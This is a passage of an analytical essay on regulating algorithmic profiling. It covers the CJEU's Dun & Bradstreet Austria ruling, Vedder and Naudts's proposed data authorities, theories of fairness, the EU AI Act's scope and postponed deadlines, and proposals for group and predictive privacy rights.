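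In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered how much detail people must be given about automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

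An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data were assigned the same value. The expert thought the company should also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

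The CJEU instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company "actually applied" to their data, even when these are complex. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the company used and how. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

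A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

This largely settles what Vedder and Naudts found unclear in the text, but it cannot make technically complex models easier to understand. An agency that does not understand its own model is now in breach of the law, which may lead agencies to choose simpler models. That would benefit applicants.

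### Explanations without a standard of fairness

Suppose the agency complies and tells Daniel that he would have got the loan if he had moved only once. If its records are wrong, he can have them corrected. In CK's case, disclosure revealed a contradiction that the company had to explain. Transparency can settle disputes of this kind without any theory of fairness, so it can do more than Vedder suggests when he calls it "just the beginning".

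But if Daniel did move twice, the explanation shows that the agency applied its rule correctly. He has a right to contest the decision, but he now needs a reason why a bank should not penalize him for moving when his employer transferred him, and the explanation does not contain one.

The GDPR does require fair processing, and its preamble calls for sound statistical procedures and for measures against discriminatory effects based on ethnic origin, health and other listed grounds. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU said that a national law authorising automated decisions must also comply with the regulation's general principles. Vedder and Naudts argue that sound statistics do not remove the dangers that come from context, and that a list of familiar grounds will miss groups nobody has thought of. People who move house often are one such group. The GDPR's fairness requirement could cover them,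 but a court would have to decide what a lender must do to meet it.

German law sets a more definite standard. Paragraph 31 of the federal data protection act forbids scores based only on addresses, requires data that are demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method, and lets agencies count an unpaid debt only in certain circumstances, such as after a final judgment or if the debtor has acknowledged it. Legislators had to decide that judging people by their address alone was unacceptable, and they would still have had to decide this if the formula had been published. The rule might still not help Daniel, because the agency also uses payment histories and its statistics may be sound. The referring court seriously doubted that the paragraph was compatible with the GDPR, and the CJEU left that court to decide.

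Vedder and Naudts also think the GDPR directs the account mainly to the data subject, although authorities can inspect records and the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, can issue guidelines on profiling. Daniel's explanation covers only his own case, so it does not show him whether the same rule refuses thousands of nurses and soldiers whose work makes them move. A data protection authority could look for that pattern, but Vedder and Naudts question whether a body concerned with data protection can do justice to all the other interests at stake.

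Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who study law and technology, raised a similar doubt in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). They warned of a "transparency fallacy": people mostly lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation, the same things they lack when a website asks for their consent. They saw more promise in other parts of the GDPR, including impact assessments and certification, which do not depend on each individual taking action. CK did take action, and an Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed her right to information. That decision became final, but the city authorities in Vienna then refused to enforce it. In February 2025, more than five years after she had won, the CJEU's ruling sent her case back to the Vienna court.

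## Vedder's proposed regulatory regime and the EU AI Act

In the last paragraph of the 2018 chapter, Vedder proposes a regulatory regime that would first of all enable people to deliberate about how data processing may affect humans. It would not start from a list of banned uses, which fits his view that it is often hard to see what is unfair about a grouping that discrimination law does not mention.

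The regime would make the parties who control the processing accountable, whether or not the data are personal. Under the GDPR, they would most obviously account to the data subject. There is no data subject when a seed company trains a system on soil and rainfall data, so public authorities would receive the reports. Controllers might also have to keep records of their processing, write impact assessments and follow transparency rules. The GDPR already contains versions of these three duties, but Vedder wants data authorities that are "not merely personal data authorities". Their members would include representatives of companies and NGOs, as well as ethicists and lawyers, who can help to articulate moral and legal problems.

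Under Vedder's regime, the agency in the invented credit case might have to report its finding about borrowers who move house before selling it to a bank. A banker on the authority could confirm that the statistics are sound. Someone from a tenants' organisation might reply that people on short leases rarely choose to move, and an ethicist might ask whether a move ordered by an employer should count against anyone. The GDPR would not prompt this discussion, because the finding alone is not personal data. The discussion also would not depend on Daniel, the refused borrower, noticing that something was wrong.

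### Monitoring, sector authorities and codes of conduct

In their 2017 article, Vedder and Naudts give some of the detail, though only as "rudimentary contours". They see impact assessments as a first step. They also want oversight bodies to monitor industries that rely heavily on algorithms, because learning systems produce results that nobody predicted. Once monitoring has shown where the risks are, legislators could set up authorities for those contexts, much as discrimination law concentrates on areas such as employment and education.

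Vedder and Naudts warn that a single authority representing specific interests may miss effects that spill from one sector into another. Sector authorities could have the same weakness. A banking authority, for example, might never learn that a phone operator refuses contracts on the basis of credit scores, unless the authorities share what they find.

Vedder and Naudts also suggest codes of conduct. The GDPR encourages trade associations to write them, and its preamble says that the associations should consult stakeholders and that the codes can adjust controllers' duties to the level of risk. Vedder and Naudts regret that neither idea appears in the binding articles. They regard such codes as a contribution to accountability that is not sufficient by itself.

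In a footnote, they raise doubts about their own approach. Organisations with conflicting interests may refuse to take part, and any cooperation has to respect competition law. Banks that meet to discuss which applicants they refuse, for example, could end up agreeing to refuse the same ones. The footnote also describes a much more centralised scheme by Pierre Bellanger, who would treat data as a common good. Any collection or processing of personal data would need authorisation from a Data Agency, and companies would compete on how well they use data rather than on who owns it.

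Vedder and Naudts call this far-reaching and do not adopt it. Following the GDPR, they try not to rule out useful applications of data from the outset. This is more permissive than Vedder's starting point in 1998, when he asked whether the law should ban making certain profiles altogether.

### What Vedder leaves open

In the 2018 chapter, Vedder does not specify the authority's powers. If it can only advise, the credit agency may sell its finding anyway. If it can forbid the sale, its members need a way to settle disagreements between the banker and the ethicist, and Vedder does not mention voting, vetoes or appeals.

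Vedder also does not rank the values at stake, although they conflict in his example. An authority would have to choose between fair access to information, which supports publishing the finding about owners of Corsas and terriers, and a right not to know, which supports sparing Mary from learning it.

The regime also needs a threshold. It covers even data about things, and Vedder gives no rule for deciding which companies are exempt from the paperwork, so Purtova's worry about duties that nobody could meet or enforce applies here too.

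Vedder could not settle all this in four pages, but the gap over values is awkward for his argument. He faults transparency for supplying no standard of right and wrong, and a committee does not supply one either, though its members' job is to look for one.

### Which kind of fairness?

Seven years later, Naudts and Vedder (2025) wrote about possible standards in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*. They set out positions on fairness that an authority would have to choose between, but do not try to settle what fairness is.

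Procedural fairness concerns how someone reaches a decision, and substantive fairness concerns the goal or outcome the decision should bring about. Naudts and Vedder start with the procedural idea that decisions should not be arbitrary, and take three readings of "arbitrary" from the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. A decision may be arbitrary because nobody could have foreseen it, no prior rule constrained it, or no rational justification supports it.

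Daniel's refusal could pass all three tests if the bank published its 6% limit, applied it to everyone and pointed to the agency's figures. Learning systems make the last test especially easy to pass, because their purpose is to find differences that look relevant. Impartiality does not help much either, because a system that fines all speeding drivers equally will also fine someone rushing to see a sick relative in hospital.

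Naudts and Vedder still value procedures, because people rely on consistent rules and need a way to check that a decision-maker followed them. But they think a society must first say what it wants to achieve. It can then design procedures to match, such as by requiring more safeguards the more a system interferes with people's life choices.

Theories of justice differ on what that aim should be. Distributive theories concern the share of goods and opportunities each person gets. The best known is John Rawls's, which includes the difference principle. Under this principle, once everyone has equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the least advantaged. Naudts and Vedder suggest that regulators could use the principle to choose between designs. In the invented insurance case, it would probably favour covering the owners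 who will fall ill.

Relational theories, such as Iris Marion Young's, concern how people and institutions treat one another. On this view, a classification can wrong people whatever its results, by stereotyping them or leaving them without a say in the conditions of their lives. Naudts and Vedder mention Dutch risk scores for childcare benefits, which were based on the assumption that ethnic minorities and poor people were more likely to commit fraud. They write that such acts "generalize, misrepresent, and deindividualize persons". Vedder had already written about deindividualization in 1999.

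This fits the Dutch families better than it fits Mary, because the history of prejudice against ethnic minorities makes the insult obvious. But Naudts and Vedder do not want to limit the concern to familiar groups. They ask whether a lender that judged applicants' trustworthiness by their keystrokes would also deserve scrutiny, if the aim is equal opportunity or equal standing for all.

They also want the people most affected to inform these judgements from their own experience. Vedder's 2018 list of members did not mention these people. Benefit claimants could easily send a representative, but a group identified only by an algorithm could not.

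Naudts and Vedder do not rank the theories, so the members of an authority could still disagree after reading them. They mention one way to handle such disagreement, Marijn Sax's "agonistic" approach, which leaves any consensus open to challenge rather than relying on procedures to produce a lasting one. This suits a committee of rival interests, but the credit agency still needs to know whether it may sell its finding.

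### The AI Act's scope

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, removes one of the obstacles Vedder described in 2018, because its definition of an AI system does not mention personal data. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A system trained on anonymous data about borrowers or on rainfall data can therefore qualify.

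Most of the Act's duties, however, depend on how risky the use is. The Act bans a few practices and applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products. Others are listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment, essential services, policing and migration. Two of its entries match the cases Vedder was concerned with: systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

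Both entries concern the assessment of individuals. A bank that stops advertising cheap loans in districts with many short-term tenants is not assessing anyone's creditworthiness, so it probably falls outside the list, as do a burglary insurer that prices by region and the seed company. The Act drops the requirement that data be personal, but much of the harm Vedder feared from group profiles happens before anyone evaluates a particular person.

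A list also requires legislators to know in advance which uses are dangerous. Under the 2024 text, the Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the areas already named. This approach resembles that of Vedder and Naudts, who in 2017 wanted authorities for contexts where risks had become apparent. It is less like Vedder's 2018 proposal, which was meant to find problems that nobody had yet described.

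### Assessments, advisers and explanations

Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers, the organisations that use a system in their own work, to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use the credit and insurance systems listed in the Act. It usually does not apply to a private employer that buys a hiring system. The assessment must cover the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they may suffer, and it complements any assessment the GDPR already requires.

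This assessment is broader than data protection, as Vedder wanted, and considers groups as well as individuals. But the bank writes it alone and notifies the supervising authority of the result. Only the preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society. Vedder and Naudts had made the same complaint about GDPR codes of conduct.

Two other bodies look more like Vedder's authority. Article 67 of the 2024 text creates an advisory forum with members from industry, small firms, civil society and academia. Under Article 68, the Commission selects independent experts for a scientific panel based on their knowledge of AI. The forum advises the Commission and the board of national representatives, while the panel supports enforcement, especially for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Neither body receives reports from insurers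 or decides whether their profiles are fair. National market surveillance authorities supervise most systems, so the Act largely separates deliberation from decision-making.

The amended Article 77 comes closer to Vedder's wish for authorities that look beyond personal data. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), national bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, and the two must cooperate. These bodies can obtain documents only where their mandate requires it. An equality body whose mandate covers sex, ethnicity and age may therefore have no ground to request documents about a system that disadvantages terrier owners.

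Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system significantly affects them. Daniel's bank would have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so the bank could not avoid it by involving an adviser. The European consumer organisation BEUC reports in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it had called for such a right.

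The right may add little in practice. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, and an essay published by AlgoSoc argues that it is overshadowed by the GDPR's equivalent. Vedder's objection to transparency also applies to this right.

### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The relevant dates are now these:

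| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices (some added bans from 2 December 2026) | 2 February 2025 |
| Governance, including the advisory forum and scientific panel | 2 August 2025 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for uses listed in Annex III, including Article 27 assessments | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

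So Daniel's bank does not yet have to write an impact assessment under the Act. Whether he already has a right to an explanation under Article 86 is less clear. That article lies outside the postponed chapter, which suggests it already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed, so the bank could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system to explain.

The amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use on the starting date only if their design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank therefore has a reason to install its scoring system early and leave the design alone. Whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change could matter a great deal.

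Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A system that conforms to an official European standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

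Naudts and Vedder object to this reliance on standards. They think the Act gives providers and "opaque" standardisation bodies considerable power to decide what fairness means, and leaves the public few ways to contest the choice. Following Atoosa Kasirzadeh, they add that most mathematical measures of fairness rest on a distributive idea of justice, so a system could meet such a measure perfectly and still stereotype people.

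### Other remedies

Some writers would create new rights instead of new authorities. Mittelstadt bases his case for group privacy on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that privacy protects identity. On that view, information about a person or group is part of who they are, so an organisation can wrong them by creating new information about them without consent, even if it never acts on that information. Mittelstadt concedes that a group formed by an algorithm cannot act for itself, but thinks others can work out what it would want. One of his models is the American class action, where the owners of a faulty car, for example, become a group only when someone sues.

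Critics accept that families and friends can have secrets to protect as a group, but they doubt that people who merely share a feature can hold a right to privacy together. Researchers infer a smoker's risk of disease from data on other smokers, and an absolute right against such inferences would rule out much ordinary medicine. At most, each smoker has a limited right as an individual. Vedder had likewise assigned categorical privacy to a group's members, not to the group itself.

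Mühlhoff's idea of predictive privacy avoids this dispute. An organisation violates people's predictive privacy if it uses data on many others to predict sensitive information about them without their knowledge or against their will, and the predictions lead to decisions that affect someone's wellbeing or freedom. Mühlhoff would regulate trained models as well as personal records, even when the training data are anonymous. His approach would cover the credit agency before it scores Daniel, but not the seed company, which predicts nothing about people. Regulators would also have to decide which predictions are acceptable.

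In 2019 Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a right to reasonable inferences. Before drawing a high-risk inference about someone, a company would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that the inference is relevant to the decision, and that the data and methods are reliable. The person could then challenge the result. In Daniel's case, the agency might easily prove that its statistics are reliable, but it would also have to argue that a house move is an acceptable basis for judging a borrower. At present Daniel has to argue that it isn't, without knowing what other borrowers experienced.

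Of these rights, this one addresses Vedder's complaint about transparency most directly, because the company must give a justification and not just a description. Someone must still decide which justifications are acceptable. The authority Vedder proposes could do that if legislators gave it the power to reject a company's answer.
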